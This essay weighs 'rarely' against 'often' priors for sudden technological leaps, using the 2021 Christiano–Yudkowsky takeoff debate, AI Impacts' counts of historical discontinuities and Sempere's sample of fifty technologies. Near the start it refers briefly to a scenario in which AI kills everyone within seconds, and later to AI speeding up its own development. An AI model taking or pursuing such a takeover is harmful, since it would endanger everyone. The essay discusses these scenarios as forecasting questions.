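# How often do technological surprises happen? Two priors for transformative change, and how to test them

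## The disagreement and what each side claims

Every forecast of a new technology rests partly on a prior about how often technology surprises people. A prior is the probability a person gives to something before looking at the details of the case. Some forecasters hold the "rarely" prior: they assume that startling leaps rarely happen, so anyone who predicts one needs special evidence for it. Others hold the "often" prior: they assume that such leaps happen often and that people who trust smooth trends keep missing them.

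The slogans are too vague to test. Much of their content comes from online conversations in 2021 between Paul Christiano and Eliezer Yudkowsky, two researchers who work on the risks of advanced artificial intelligence. They argued about whether artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do the full range of intellectual work that people do, would arrive by steady improvement or in a sudden leap. Yudkowsky had debated much the same question with the economist Robin Hanson in 2008, as Scott Alexander recounts in *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* (2022), and Christiano later took up the gradualist side. World output now doubles about every 25 years, and Christiano expects it to double within some four-year period before it first doubles within a single year. Yudkowsky expects no such intermediate stage. In his written comments on Christiano's case (Yudkowsky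 and Christiano, 2021), his main scenario is that growth stays at 5% a year until AI kills everyone within seconds.

### Christiano's position

In a follow-up discussion with Ngo and colleagues, Christiano stated two general beliefs, either of which counts against sudden wins from little work. The first is that making something valuable usually takes a lot of work, which he regards as a strong empirical fact about technology. The second is that bigger returns draw in more people, which he regards as a slightly weaker fact about sociology. So by the time a goal is very valuable, many people have already been searching for ways to reach it, and one more small idea is unlikely to put anyone far ahead of the rest. The "rarely" prior is strongest in crowded fields, where many people and a lot of money are already devoted to improving the same measure of success.

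Christiano thinks big wins become harder to achieve within each industry as it grows, not across the world as a whole. In the conversation between Christiano, Cotra and Yudkowsky, he accepted that a team much larger than all earlier efforts can make giant improvements, and that a small team can get lucky, though less often as the field fills up. His examples were AlexNet, the image-recognition network of 2012, and the transformer, the 2017 design behind today's language models, both produced by small groups. He judged the transformer a smaller win than AlexNet and expected later wins to keep shrinking. He also acknowledged evidence against his view. He said he was surprised that, on his reading of the original transformer paper, the new design reduced the computing needed roughly a hundredfold for English–German translation and about tenfold for English–French.

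The Wright brothers' first flight fits this picture. Ajeya Cotra, an AI forecaster who often spoke for Christiano's view in these talks, pointed out that almost nobody was trying to improve "height flown". Many people were trying to lower the cost of each mile travelled, and on Christiano's view the first flight did not abruptly change that cost. Aircraft became important to travel only after a long period of investment. The view allows exceptions, but they need a reason. Perhaps nobody was trying, or the device used a physical process that no earlier device had used, as nuclear weapons did.

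Two other participants described problems with expecting a jump without a specific reason. The researcher Carl Shulman already expected AI to speed up its own development. He called it a "separate, additional miracle" for a single algorithm, with no weaker predecessors, to also bring an unprecedented leap in performance at just that moment, and he sharply lowered his probability for it. Holden Karnofsky, co-founder of the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, raised a worry about consistency in the discussion among Christiano and colleagues. If he gave more than 5% probability to the kind of jump Yudkowsky had in mind, he did not see how to avoid giving more than 5% to each of countless startups with a plausible story about how it would revolutionise its industry, even though most of them never do.

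This prior is a starting point and doesn't rule out sudden change. Christiano still put the chance of a fast takeoff, in which powerful AI arrives suddenly, at about one in three, according to Alexander's *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*.

### Yudkowsky's position

Yudkowsky sees no rule behind the same flight. "They built the Wright Flyer. It flew. Previous stuff didn't fly. It happens," he told Christiano and colleagues. In his view, anyone can use hindsight to fit the event into a grand story about industry and travel, but he knew of nobody who had lived through such a period and used that kind of story to predict the next surprise. He made one exception, for cases where a quantity has followed a steady graph, people know what a certain level of it will mean, and that level is close compared with the length of the graph so far.

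Yudkowsky claims that the forerunners of an invention often have nothing like a proportional effect, not that inventions lack forerunners. A nearly critical pile existed about an hour before the first nuclear pile went critical in Chicago. The Wright brothers built prototypes, but not prototypes that flew 80% slower. In his exchange with Christiano, Yudkowsky attacked the inference from "an earlier system contained 95% of the technology" to "an earlier system had at least 10% of the impact", and asked which cryptocurrency had appeared a year before Bitcoin with nearly all the same ideas and a tenth of the transactions. He added that chimpanzees have most of the human brain's machinery but nothing close to a tenth of the human effect on the planet. Some underlying quantity may well be continuous in all these cases, but he argues that "the real world is allowed to do discontinuous things to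 you anyways."

Part of Yudkowsky's distrust comes from personal experience. He had spent years writing essays in the belief that if one person like him existed, there must be many others almost like him whom the right material could help develop. He judged that this had largely failed. He told Christiano and colleagues that Steve Jobs, with unlimited money to offer, had also failed to find a successor 90% as good as himself. He took both as cases where gradualism sounded sensible but was wrong. This argument is weaker than his others. He was recalling the Jobs story from a conversation, and Shulman answered that ordinary statistics already predict such gaps, since people who are extreme on several traits at once are extremely rare. Christiano replied that thousands of technologies and AI benchmarks resemble future AI progress much more closely than a search for a chief executive does.

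In the talk with Christiano and colleagues, Yudkowsky said that when people can measure a trend on a benchmark, he leans towards expecting it to continue next time, partly because developers tune their systems to the benchmark. He expects occasional breaks across a whole portfolio of trends, when somebody finds a new method on the level of the transformer. In the follow-up discussion, Christiano argued that Yudkowsky must start from "this year is probably going to be boring" too, because batteries, solar panels and microscopes have so many uneventful years that he would otherwise be surprised every year.

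Christiano and Yudkowsky agree about most weeks and years, but disagree about how often exceptions occur and how large they are. Yudkowsky expected further wins as large as the transformer in a crowded field, and Christiano did not. This disagreement left little to bet on in the short run, because both men forecast the next year by extending current trends. They took months to agree on a bet, which was about the International Mathematical Olympiad. Yudkowsky also does not fully accept the "often" prior as a description of his view. He says that he makes little use of base rates, and that he discusses ships and bridges mainly because his opponents think them relevant.

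### Priors, base rates and evidence

A base rate is how often an event has happened in the cases where it could have. If one technology in 20 made a huge leap, the base rate is 5%. Those 20 technologies are the reference class, the past cases used to calculate the rate. Someone who has no special information about a 21st technology can take 5% as a prior. Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, reasoned this way with Christiano and colleagues, using one in 20 as a made-up figure.

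Evidence then moves the prior, and a likelihood ratio measures how far. The ratio is an outcome's probability under one view divided by its probability under the other. If one forecaster gave rain a 60% chance and another gave it 30%, a wet day favours the first by 2 to 1. A ratio of 2 to 1 is one bit of evidence. Bits from independent outcomes add up, so two such days give two bits, or 4 to 1.

In Shah's example, a random sentence generator produces the claim that Alice, a real person about whom he knows nothing else, has a fake skeleton hidden in her home. Shah would give this less than 10% and would happily bet against it, based only on the other people he has met, most of whom don't have one. For illustration, the prior can be set at 5%, or odds of 1 to 19. If skeleton owners are twice as likely as other people to love Halloween, learning that Alice loves it provides one bit of evidence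 and moves the odds to 2 to 19, still under 10%. If they are 64 times as likely to run a haunted house, learning instead that she runs one provides six bits and raises the probability to about 77%. A low prior can therefore still lead to a high final probability if the evidence is specific enough. Shah's objection about AI was that he saw no evidence about the technology specific enough to move him far from his prior.

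The choice of reference class is the weak point. The statistician David Hand observes that anyone can make the estimated probability as large as they like by making the class broad enough. In the 2021 debate, according to Alexander, Christiano's favourite examples were the Agricultural and Industrial Revolutions, chess programs, ships, computers and world output. Yudkowsky's were Bitcoin, nuclear weapons, the step from chimpanzees to humans, the Wright brothers, and the DeepMind programs AlphaGo (for the board game Go) and AlphaFold (for protein structures). Alexander calls trading such comparisons "reference class tennis". A systematic count, such as the one by the research group AI Impacts, at least keeps the two sides from choosing the examples themselves.

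### Four meanings of "crazy"

A careful count can't settle the disagreement unless both sides agree on what they are counting. Rob Bensinger, a colleague of Yudkowsky's, quotes Christiano's objection that Yudkowsky's model predicts "crazy stuff at the end but no crazy stuff beforehand". The word "crazy" can mean at least four things.

A technological surprise can mean a jump (some sources say "discontinuity"), which is progress on a measured quantity far above what its earlier trend predicted. Whether a jump took place depends on which quantity is measured and how the earlier trend is drawn, and people can disagree about both long after the event. Yudkowsky counts AlphaGo as a break in the trend of Go-playing strength. Christiano mostly rejected the example, because AlphaGo added neural networks to existing Go programs in an almost obvious way. He expected a similar disagreement about its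 successor, AlphaGo Zero. He would say it was no better than the deep-learning trend, extrapolated backwards, would predict, and Yudkowsky would answer that nobody had been measuring that trend before.

The arrival of a new capability is a different kind of event, and the Wright Flyer is the standard example. Such firsts are common, many appear in weak prototypes, and they need not change any metric that people were tracking.

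Another kind of surprise is an event that forecasters thought unlikely. This kind depends as much on the forecasters as on the event. Enrico Fermi called a nuclear chain reaction a "remote" possibility, by which he meant about 10%, and four years later he oversaw the first one. Commenters on *Failures in technology forecasting* still dispute whether his forecast was a failure. It was not necessarily one, since events with a 10% chance should happen about one time in ten.

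Finally, "crazy" can mean enormous in its effects, and enormous effects do not require a jump. British output grew through the Industrial Revolution on what Alexander calls a nice smooth exponential curve. He also imagines an AI whose intelligence, on some scale like IQ, triples every year. The year it goes from 5 to 15 results in a minor paper about a benchmark, but the same rate of progress later takes it from 66 to 200 in a year and transforms society.

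Christiano's claim is mainly about jumps in measures that many people are trying to improve, while Yudkowsky's best examples are mostly new capabilities and enormous effects. The Wright Flyer can therefore be a fair example of what Yudkowsky describes without being a counterexample to Christiano's claim. Christiano anticipated this when he told Cotra and Yudkowsky that no tracked measure would jump, that Yudkowsky would point to new applications instead, and that he himself would reply that they were not worth much.

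### How both slogans can be true

Suppose that the two sides settle on one meaning. The slogans can still both be right. Take 50 possible events, each with a 2% chance of happening in any given year, and let them be independent, so that one event's happening does not change the chances of the rest. Each is individually rare: on average it comes once in 50 years. The chance that a year passes with none of them is 0.98 multiplied by itself 50 times:

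0.98^50 ≈ 0.364

At least one of them therefore happens in about 64% of years, and two or more happen in about 26%. Over a decade, at least one is almost certain to happen, but any event a forecaster names in advance has only about an 18% chance.

Insurers know well how small risks add up. The Society of Actuaries' *What Are the Odds?* considers ten variables in a company's plans, each with a 1% chance of turning out badly in a year. The chance of at least one bad result is nearly 10% in the first year and 39.5% over five years.

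In this imaginary world, a person who looks back over the year's news and asks whether anything crazy happened will answer yes in most years. Someone who predicts on January 1 that a particular one of the 50 events won't happen that year will be right 98% of the time. The two don't disagree about any facts. To get from "something surprising happens most years" to a probability for one particular surprise, a forecaster also needs to know how many candidates there are. If there were 500 candidates at 0.2% each, surprises would come just as often, but each one would be a tenth as likely.

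## Counting past jumps in technology

AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015) tries to count the times progress has jumped far ahead of its past trend, to learn how often this happens and in what circumstances. AI Impacts kept extending it until April 2020, by which time it covered 38 measures of progress in about 21 areas, from the height of buildings to the strength of chess programs.

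### How the researchers measured a jump

AI Impacts collected suggestions by asking on Facebook and Quora, offering a bounty on their website, and searching Google Images for graphs with abrupt bends. This produced about ninety technological changes that somebody thought might have been sudden. According to *Methodology for discontinuous progress investigation*, they never examined, or never finished examining, around fifty suggestions.

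For each case they pursued, the researchers picked one or more measures and looked for historical data. The choice of measure matters because an invention can affect many measures but cause a jump in only one. For example, a better cotton gin (a machine that removes the seeds from cotton) might raise the pounds of cotton ginned per worker per day, lower the cost of ginning a dollar's worth of cotton, or change the number of injured workers. The researchers left out measures that jump for trivial reasons, such as one shop's weekly deliveries of seltzer to a researcher's street.

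Next, they estimated how fast progress had been going up to each data point. They normally allowed only a straight line, which adds the same amount every year, or an exponential curve, which adds the same percentage every year. In doubtful cases they leaned towards the exponential. A single jump did not make them expect faster progress from then on, but after two in a row they started a new, steeper trend. They calculated the past rate of progress as the average between the first and last points of the stretch of data they had chosen.

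For a straight-line trend, the size of a jump is then:

jump in years = (new record − old record) ÷ (old progress per year) − years since the old record

Suppose the last record, set five years ago, was 600 units, and records had been rising by two units a year. A new device reaches 800. The extra 200 units equal 100 years of progress at the old rate, and they took five years to arrive, so the jump is 95 years. For an exponential trend, the calculation is the same but uses logarithms of the records. Because the calculation subtracts the waiting time, catching up after a long pause doesn't count as a jump. If a century passes without progress and then a century's worth arrives at once, the jump is zero.

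Measuring jumps in years lets the researchers compare ships with superconductors, but it also makes small advances look large when the trend is slow. In 1569 Beauvais Cathedral exceeded the height of the tallest structure of recent decades by about two metres. That counts as a jump of more than a hundred years because record heights had risen so little over the previous millennia.

AI Impacts therefore sorts jumps by size and robustness. It calculates the size of each jump, and calls a jump of ten to a hundred years "moderate" and one of at least a hundred years "large". It calls such a jump "robust" if a researcher looking at a graph also judged that the old trend was clear enough for the new point to fall well outside any plausible continuation of it. The Beauvais jump is large but not robust.

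### What they found

The researchers found 88 jumps of at least ten years, 39 of them large. Only 20 were robust, and 14 were both large and robust. Some events caused jumps in several measures at once, so the 88 jumps come from 63 events. Ten of these events produced a large robust jump, and the other 53 produced only smaller or less robust ones. (Katja Grace (2020), in *Discontinuous progress in history*, puts the number of trends at 37, while the full tables have 38.)

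| Event | Measure | Size of jump |
|---|---|---|
| Pyramid of Djoser, about 2650 BC | Height of the tallest structure | Over 1,000 years |
| The steamship *Great Eastern*, 1858 | Ship size | About 400 years |
| First transatlantic telegraph cable, 1858 | Speed of a short message across the Atlantic | 2,085 years |
| Second transatlantic telegraph cable, 1866 | Speed of a short message across the Atlantic | 1,335 years |
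| The Paris Gun, a German artillery piece, 1918 | Altitude of a man-made object | 227 years |
| First non-stop transatlantic flight, 1919 | Speed of crossing the Atlantic | 351 years |
| George Washington Bridge, 1931 | Longest bridge span | About 130 years |
| First nuclear weapons, 1945 | Explosive power per kilogram | About 7,000 years |
| First intercontinental ballistic missile, 1957 | Speed of a military payload across the Atlantic | About 500 years |
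| The ceramic superconductor YBa2Cu3O7, 1987 | Highest temperature of superconduction | 140 years |

Twelve of the 38 trends, or 32%, had at least one large robust jump. Twenty, or 53%, had a jump of some kind. In the average trend, large robust jumps accounted for about 14% of total progress.

A technology's importance is a poor guide to whether it made the list. The *Great Eastern* weighed about five times as much as any earlier ship, and by many measures nobody built a bigger one for forty years, but it never filled its cargo holds and ran at a loss for years. Penicillin, by contrast, caused no jump of even ten years in American deaths from syphilis. Eli Whitney's cotton gin of 1793 was a moderate jump at best, and two obscure earlier gins appear to have been much bigger jumps, though the data is patchy. AlexNet, one of Christiano's examples of a big win by a small team, was less than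 ten years ahead of its trend, although the researchers had only two years of earlier competition results to compare it with.

### A jump and a smooth trend in numbers

Nuclear weapons are the clearest jump. Explosives are compared by relative effectiveness, the number of kilograms of TNT that would produce the same explosion as one kilogram of the explosive. The researchers put gunpowder at 0.5 in the year 800 and hexanitrobenzene, the best explosive before the bomb, at 1.85 in 1942. Effectiveness had grown 3.7-fold in 1,142 years, doubling about once every 605 years.

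"Fat Man", the bomb of 1945, stood at about 4,500. That is some 2,430 times the old record, or a little over 11 doublings:

11.25 doublings × 605 years ≈ 6,800 years

Only three years had passed since the last record, so subtracting them hardly changes the answer. AI Impacts' *Effect of nuclear weapons on historic trends in explosives* rounds it to 7,000 years. The jump still exceeds 3,000 years if past progress is modeled as a straight line, or as an exponential that leaves out gunpowder. Explosives kept improving afterward. In *AI and the Big Nuclear Discontinuity* (2015), Grace puts the best explosive of 1960 at five million times the power of TNT.

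The first nuclear weapons were the biggest robust jump of the modern era in explosive power per kilogram, but AI Impacts found no sign that they gave more explosive power per dollar. In 2014 dollars, a ton of TNT cost about $10,500 in 1920. An additional bomb of the 1946 type cost about $16,800 for each ton of TNT it could replace, or about $111,000 per ton with its share of development costs included. The comparison is rough because the TNT price leaves out the casing and everything else in a conventional bomb.

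Chess programs, by contrast, improved steadily. The Swedish Chess Computer Association plays them against one another on standard hardware and gives them Elo ratings, a points scale for playing strength. AI Impacts' *Historic trends in chess AI* fitted a straight line to the top rating for each year from 1984 to 2018 and found no jump equal to ten years of progress. The largest jump, in 2008, was equal to four years, partly because the association moved some programs to faster computers just as a strong new program, Deep Rybka 3, appeared. IBM's Deep Blue startled the public and made news everywhere when it beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, even though chess programs had been improving steadily for years.

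AI Impacts' *Were nuclear weapons cost-effective explosives?* suggests a reason for the contrast between kilograms and dollars. People search hardest for improvements in the measures they care about most, and if there are many small improvements to find, progress on those measures will be smooth. This is close to Christiano's claim about crowded fields, and the full set of trends gives it some support. The researchers separated "features", which are desirable but aren't a product's main purpose (such as the size of a ship), from "performance proxies", which come close to measuring that purpose (such as the cotton a worker can gin in a day). The 16 feature trends had an average of 4.6 jumps each, while the six performance trends had two jumps in total, neither of them large.

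If the 15 trends with a large jump were distributed at random among the 38, there would be about a 4% chance that none of the six performance trends had one. This is suggestive, but the trends are not independent. Building heights and ship sizes account for 46 of the 88 jumps, and the Eiffel Tower appears in three height trends. The researchers also didn't measure how much effort went into each trend, and Grace lists the effect of effort as an open question.

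### Why the count is a loose upper bound

The 32% comes from a sample chosen to find jumps, so it shouldn't be read as the chance that an ordinary technology will see a large robust jump. The researchers asked people for examples of sudden changes, then preferred the measures that seemed likely to contain them. AI Impacts describes the aim as finding out roughly how easy it is to find large jumps, and what surrounds them, since good data is too scarce for a fair sample of all technologies. Similarly, a survey of a hospital waiting room can show which illnesses exist, but the share of ill people will be far higher than in the town outside.

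This is why AI Impacts calls the result a "loose upper bound" on how often jumps occur in similar trends. It is "loose" partly because the true figure could be far lower. The researchers also studied some trends only over short periods and could have missed jumps outside them, which would bias the result downward.

Even so, the search moved Grace towards the "often" prior. She at first thought that jumps were very rare, because so many of the suggested ones turned out to be gradual. Later she and her colleagues found many jumps in places where they were not particularly looking. She concluded that jumps, including large ones, are more common than she had thought, though "still not that common".

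### How the curve and the measure change the count

A jump is a departure from an expected trend, so expecting a different trend can make it shrink or disappear. *Description vs simulated prediction* (Korzekwa, 2020) gives figures for the George Washington Bridge. Between 1826 and 1929, the longest suspension span grew from 176 to 564 metres, or 3.8 metres a year. The new bridge beat the record by more than 500 metres, which is about 130 years of progress along a straight line. But the earlier growth also fits a steady rate of 1.1% a year. On that curve, the bridge came only about 54 years early, which makes it a moderate jump instead of a large one.

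Jumps in ship size depend even more on the choice of trend curve. With the usual lines and exponentials, the tonnage of the Royal Navy's largest sailing warships and their successors has eleven jumps between 1637 and 1876. The data also fit a hyperbola, a curve that rises towards infinity at a definite date, here in the late 1860s. Measured against the hyperbola, the navy's ships made no jumps, and the *Great Eastern* was 11 or 13 years ahead of the trend instead of about 400. But few people in 1850 would have expected ship sizes to follow this curve, which implies infinitely large ships within twenty years.

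The most contested curve is for telecommunications. It tracks the bandwidth-distance product, which is the amount of data a link can carry per second multiplied by the distance it can carry it. AI Impacts' *Historic trends in telecommunications performance* (2020) first fitted ordinary exponentials, which made optical fibre a 27-year jump and two or three later developments jumps as well. AI Impacts then fitted a double exponential, a curve whose growth rate grows exponentially. No jumps of more than ten years remained, and AI Impacts judged the double exponential the better description.

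One participant in the 2021 conversations, who leaned towards the gradual view, used this result to argue that radio had probably not made a jump. But the participant also sympathized with the complaint that the researchers had found a line that made things look smooth, and would not have chosen that curve before seeing the data. The complaint is fair, because the researchers' own rule is to use lines and exponentials unless a trend is very clearly something else, and a double exponential chosen after seeing all 175 years of data doesn't test what people could have predicted along the way. Since January 2023 the page has carried a warning about uncorrected errors, though the researchers think their conclusion probably still holds.

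There are other reasons to doubt a jump in telecommunications. The data AI Impacts used skip minor improvements, and the researchers think the first optical fibres were probably no more than twice as good as the best copper cables of the day, which would be about six years of progress. Amaya and Magee reviewed 105 years of wireless technology in *The Progress in Wireless Data Transport* and found that spectral efficiency, the amount of data a slice of the radio spectrum can carry, grew fairly steadily at about 15% a year, with no need for a double exponential. But total throughput grew by 5% a year until the late 1970s, and by more than 50% a year after the arrival of cellular networks.

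A change of pace like this is easy to confuse with a jump, and the two often occur together. Grace counted 15 trends with a sharp change in their growth rate, and in 14 of them at least one such change coincided with a jump. After the new superconductor of 1987, for example, progress sped up from 0.41 degrees a year to 5.7. A jump is therefore a reason to think further rapid progress is more likely, though Grace warns that this was a quick observation that needs checking.

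The choice of measure can turn gradual progress into a jump. In 1903, aeroplanes flew at about 30 miles an hour, roughly as fast as the best ocean liners, but could cover only a few hundred feet. Their speed and range both improved over the next 16 years, but this didn't affect the record for crossing the Atlantic until an aeroplane could fly the whole distance, by which time it was about four times as fast as the ships. The jump in the record was real and mattered to anyone who wanted to cross the ocean, but someone who had followed aeroplanes as well as ships could have seen it coming.

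### Sempere's fifty technologies

Nuño Sempere, a forecaster, tried to avoid the selection problem by taking 50 technologies from a Wikipedia list on the history of technology. The list's editors were presumably not thinking about jumps, so it should be closer to a random sample. It includes aviation and nuclear technology, but also furniture, condoms, roller coasters and perpetual motion machines.

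For each technology, he read about its history, mostly on Wikipedia, and judged whether there had plausibly been a jump and how big it was. He did not require a data series, which made the method less rigorous, as he acknowledged, but let him include jumps that nobody had measured. He decided that 19 of the technologies had plausibly had a jump, 13 might have had one, and 18 probably hadn't. He rated 12 of the jumps as big, or 24% of the 50 technologies. Eleven of those were among the 19 plausible cases, and the other, the transistor, was a "maybe".

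With a sample of only fifty, the usual 95% interval runs from about 14% to 37%, even if every judgement is right and the list is random. The judgements add more uncertainty. Sempere suspected that his interest in jumps made him too ready to see them, and suggested pooling several people's assessments to correct for this.

### The disputed entries

The same participant in the 2021 conversations went through each of the twelve big entries and warned that they did not know most of the histories well. The participant thought 24% was a "pretty reasonable" estimate of the chance of a big jump at some point in a field's history, but doubted that many of the twelve were the right kind of event.

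| Technology | Sempere's reason | The reply |
|---|---|---|
| Aviation | The Wright brothers | A new capability with little effect on what people cared about |
| Nuclear technology | The first atomic and hydrogen bombs | A real break, from new physics and huge effort |
| Petroleum | Use took off from about 1850 | The amount used is the wrong measure |
| Printing | Gutenberg's press | A jump, but probably in a field with little research |
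| Spaceflight | The space race | A real break, from new physics and huge effort |
| Rockets | Spinning rockets, better nozzles, the V-2 | Sounds like a relevant jump, but needs numbers |
| Aluminium | Two new processes made it cheap | Probably a relevant jump |
| Radar | Very fast wartime development | More effort gave more progress, as the gradual view predicts |
| Radio | Marconi's system, then transistor sets | Fast progress through frequent innovations |
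| Automobile | Ford's speed of production | Few people had yet tried to speed up car production |
| Transistor | The MOSFET, the type used in integrated circuits | Worse than the older type at first |
| Polymerase chain reaction (copying DNA) | The invention itself | Probably a new capability, like flight |

Two of these objections apply well beyond this list. Aviation and the DNA method were new capabilities, not jumps in a measure that people were already trying to improve. The petroleum example treats growth in use as growth in performance. When a better product replaces a worse one, its sales can grow very quickly even if it is only slightly better. Finding a jump in performance would require a measure such as the cost of heating a home or how far people could travel.

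The transistor entry is weak because the MOSFET was at first slower and less reliable than the bipolar transistors already in use, and took decades to show its full advantage in size. Another commenter added that the number of computations a dollar could buy grew at practically the same rate before and after the MOSFET's invention in 1959. Sempere replied that the MOSFET was much better for making things small, even if it was worse in its first years. That defence shows that the invention was important, but its benefits came slowly.

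The two counts disagree about printing. Sempere was surprised that the AI Impacts researchers did not class the fall in book prices after Gutenberg as a large robust jump. They left it out because prices had apparently dropped by a similar amount not long before, when paper replaced parchment, so the second drop did not stand out. Instead, they found a change in the growth rate of book production, whose doubling time fell from 104 years to 43. Sempere had originally explained the jump by saying that Europe inherited a method the Chinese had developed for a harder script, but accepted a commenter's correction that there was almost certainly no contact between the printers and that Gutenberg's way of casting type had no Chinese precedent. Book prices fell sharply whatever the cause, so whether printing belongs in the count depends on whether one big fall soon after another still counts as a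 surprise.

On a generous reading, five of the twelve still count despite this criticism: nuclear technology, spaceflight, printing, rockets and aluminium. They would make up 10% of the whole sample.

One reader made the opposite complaint, that anyone who searches enough archives and tries enough variables can make any development look continuous, even the Industrial Revolution. The reader thought a better test was whether the effects were sudden for other large groups and their decisions. Progress in European ships, for example, was sudden for the Aztecs, even though it may have been gradual for shipbuilders. Sempere replied that he had not smoothed anything away, and that if he had, his count of 12 would be too low. The reader's test is useful to a government that wants to know when it will be surprised. But it also counts many events that neither Christiano nor Shah would treat as evidence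 against smooth progress, because someone close to the technology could have followed the whole trend.

### Putting the two counts together

A member of the AI Impacts team showed how the two studies could fit into one calculation. The team had started with all technologies, taken the ones that people suggested, dropped the unpromising ones after a little research, and collected data on the rest. Its 32% is the share of that last group that turned out to contain a large robust jump. Sempere's 24% is roughly the share of all technologies that would have looked promising enough to reach that group. Multiplying them gives

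0.24 × 0.32 ≈ 0.08

or about 8% of technologies with a large robust jump.

The two lists also overlap, which provides a small check. The team had studied eight of Sempere's technologies, seven of which he had rated as plausible big jumps and one as a medium "maybe". The team had found jumps in three, all large and robust. Three out of seven is 43%, and using that instead of 32% raises the product to about 10%. Sempere himself had arrived at 8% by assuming that a closer look would confirm a third of his big jumps. He pointed out that eight cases are too few to distinguish these figures. If the true confirmation rate were 32%, there would be a 27% chance of confirming exactly three of the eight and a 28% chance of confirming exactly two.

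The team member thought that even 8% might be too high for a single technology, because some of the entries are very broad. "Robotics", for example, contains hundreds of technologies, and only one of them needs to jump for the whole entry to count. Sempere checked whether this mattered by splitting his list into broad and narrow entries. In both groups, 24% of entries had big jumps, but the share with medium jumps was nearly three times as high in the broad group. So the broad entries may not inflate the main figure by much, but the rate could still be too high for one specific measure.

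A reasonable estimate from the two counts is therefore that about one technology in ten has had a large, clear jump in some measure at some point, with a plausible range of perhaps 5% to 24%. The evidence for this range is thin because all the estimates rest on the same 24%, which is one person's judgement, and some also take their second factor from trends that the researchers chose because they appeared to contain jumps.

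That is too often to dismiss a claimed jump as absurd. But the figure covers jumps in any measure of a technology over its whole history, which is sometimes many centuries. Someone who predicts a jump in a particular measure in the next few years is claiming much more than the counts support, especially if many people are already working to improve that measure.

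## Whether the counts carry over to transformative change

The counts cover things like ships, bridges, explosives and chess programs. Transformative change is far larger and alters how nearly everyone lives and works, as when people took up farming or moved into factories. The participants in the 2021 conversations disagreed sharply about whether anyone can learn about changes of that size from a record of smaller ones.

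### The case for carrying them over

Cotra made the more modest case. On her reading, the AI Impacts researchers had asked how often, when people put a lot of resources into improving a technology, someone finds an idea that far surpasses the previous level. The answer would apply to both bridges and AI because people try hard to improve both, even if the two have no deep similarity. She added that nobody was using bridges to forecast how much mature AI would matter, since Christiano already agreed that it would matter enormously. The counts bear only on whether it arrives in one leap or in many steps.

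People have already explored a vast range of technologies, including those of computer science, and Shulman argued that the useful ideas were not concentrated in a few enormous discoveries. With thousands or millions of people contributing, the large and small finds roughly average out. He therefore counted a huge algorithmic leap as a miracle on top of AI speeding up its own development. He expected that speedup to come from feedback, as AI improves the software and hardware used to produce better AI.

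He allowed that a big jump crosses many milestones at once, so any given milestone is more likely to fall inside a jump than the rarity of jumps suggests. The AI Impacts figures can be used to estimate this effect roughly. Large robust jumps supplied about 14% of total progress in the average trend, so a milestone placed at random along such a trend would have about a 14% chance of falling inside one. The true figure is probably lower, because the researchers chose trends that seemed likely to contain jumps. Shulman similarly concluded that a jump helps more often than one might think, but that most milestones are reached through ordinary progress.

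Shulman's argument is weaker if the two events have the same cause. Yudkowsky pictures general intelligence as starting to work only once enough pieces are in place. If one discovery both makes AI far more capable and lets it improve itself, there is only one improbable event to explain. Shulman's extra penalty applies in full only if AI could begin to speed up its own development without such a discovery. The essay *Will AI undergo discontinuous progress?* suggests that it could, because an AI that speeds up research slightly should come before one that speeds it up enormously, unless some threshold separates them.

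AI Impacts' *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI* starts from the low base rate and looks for reasons to make AGI an exception. One possible reason is that intelligence might depend on a single simple algorithm, which somebody could find all at once. The paper answers that people have invented many simple things before, and jumps are still rare. Another is that anyone who builds one AGI can quickly make thousands of copies. But the same is true of audio players, and a new player doesn't transform the world's music overnight, because it replaces millions of copies of a slightly worse one. The paper finds no way for copying to create a jump, though it can magnify one that has already happened.

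They found none of these arguments convincing, though they called the question open. They described the base rate as "extremely low" when they had verified only around five jumps of more than ten years. Their later count reached 63 events, which weakens that starting point. Expecting a jump therefore takes less special evidence than they then supposed, though the later count doesn't make AGI an exception.

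### The case against

Bensinger asked the others to imagine two universes, only one of which contains an undiscovered algorithm that can reason about science as well as a person can without needing huge amounts of computing power. He saw no reason why ships or bridges should have grown more abruptly in that universe than in the other. If he is right, a long list of smooth trends in ships and bridges is almost no evidence about which universe we live in.

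He did think of two possible links. One is that people may generally expect more drama than they get, in which case the record is a reason to be wary of their judgement. The other may be how easy the world's principles are to find and exploit. If they were very easy, inventors would keep making world-changing breakthroughs in every field, and AGI would probably be one more of them. In our world, they seem harder to find and exploit than that. Richard Ngo, an AI researcher, agreed with the second link and added a third, how competitive innovation is. Bensinger accepted that such links exist but thought them very weak.

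Shah thought the links could be strong even if nobody knew what they were. Suppose that discoveries with an immediate large impact are extremely rare in dozens of unrelated fields. Shah found it reasonable to infer that some unknown common cause makes them rare, and that it will probably keep operating until there is evidence that it has stopped. The alternative is to treat each field as different and infer nothing about the next one. Bensinger accepted Shah's form of argument but doubted that it could justify calling a sudden leap in AI absurd.

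To show why, Bensinger imagined an alien who visits Earth in 1800 and predicts that new physics will let people build bombs able to destroy cities. He asked how likely the first such bomb would be to set fire to the atmosphere and end the world. He thought that even a little uncertain reasoning about physics would be more useful for answering this than the whole history of boats and buildings. Shah replied that he would start from the low base rate and move away from it after learning that the bomb used entirely new physics. He saw no equivalent detail in the case of AI, and asked why human-level intelligence should be more of a turning point than the first bridge longer than ten metres.

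Bensinger answered that a precedent already exists, because human intelligence has transformed the planet once. He argued that someone trying to build a new kind of human should no longer consider how rarely new technologies take over the world. He said that doing so would be like entering a bookshop and worrying that it might not stock a certain book because most shops don't sell books.

The human precedent is a single case that biologists can't rerun, and people disagree about how to interpret it. The investor Jaan Tallinn summarised the two readings. In the first, evolution stumbled on the core of general reasoning, and our ancestors went "from banana classifiers to spaceship builders". In the second, human brains only passed the point at which people could accumulate culture, and the accumulated culture made spaceships possible. AI Impacts and Christiano both pointed out that evolution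 was not selecting for skill at science, so a sudden improvement in that skill is less surprising than if engineers had been working on it. Christiano conceded, though, that humans' complete victory over other species looks more like Yudkowsky's forecast than his own.

Yudkowsky rejected the whole method. He imagined Shulman and Christiano near the dawn of humanity, measuring how high different species could fly to calculate how surprising it would be for a species to leave the atmosphere. The measurements could all be accurate and still have no bearing on spaceflight. But he chose this example knowing that humans had reached space, so it shows that a base rate can fail, not how often base rates fail.

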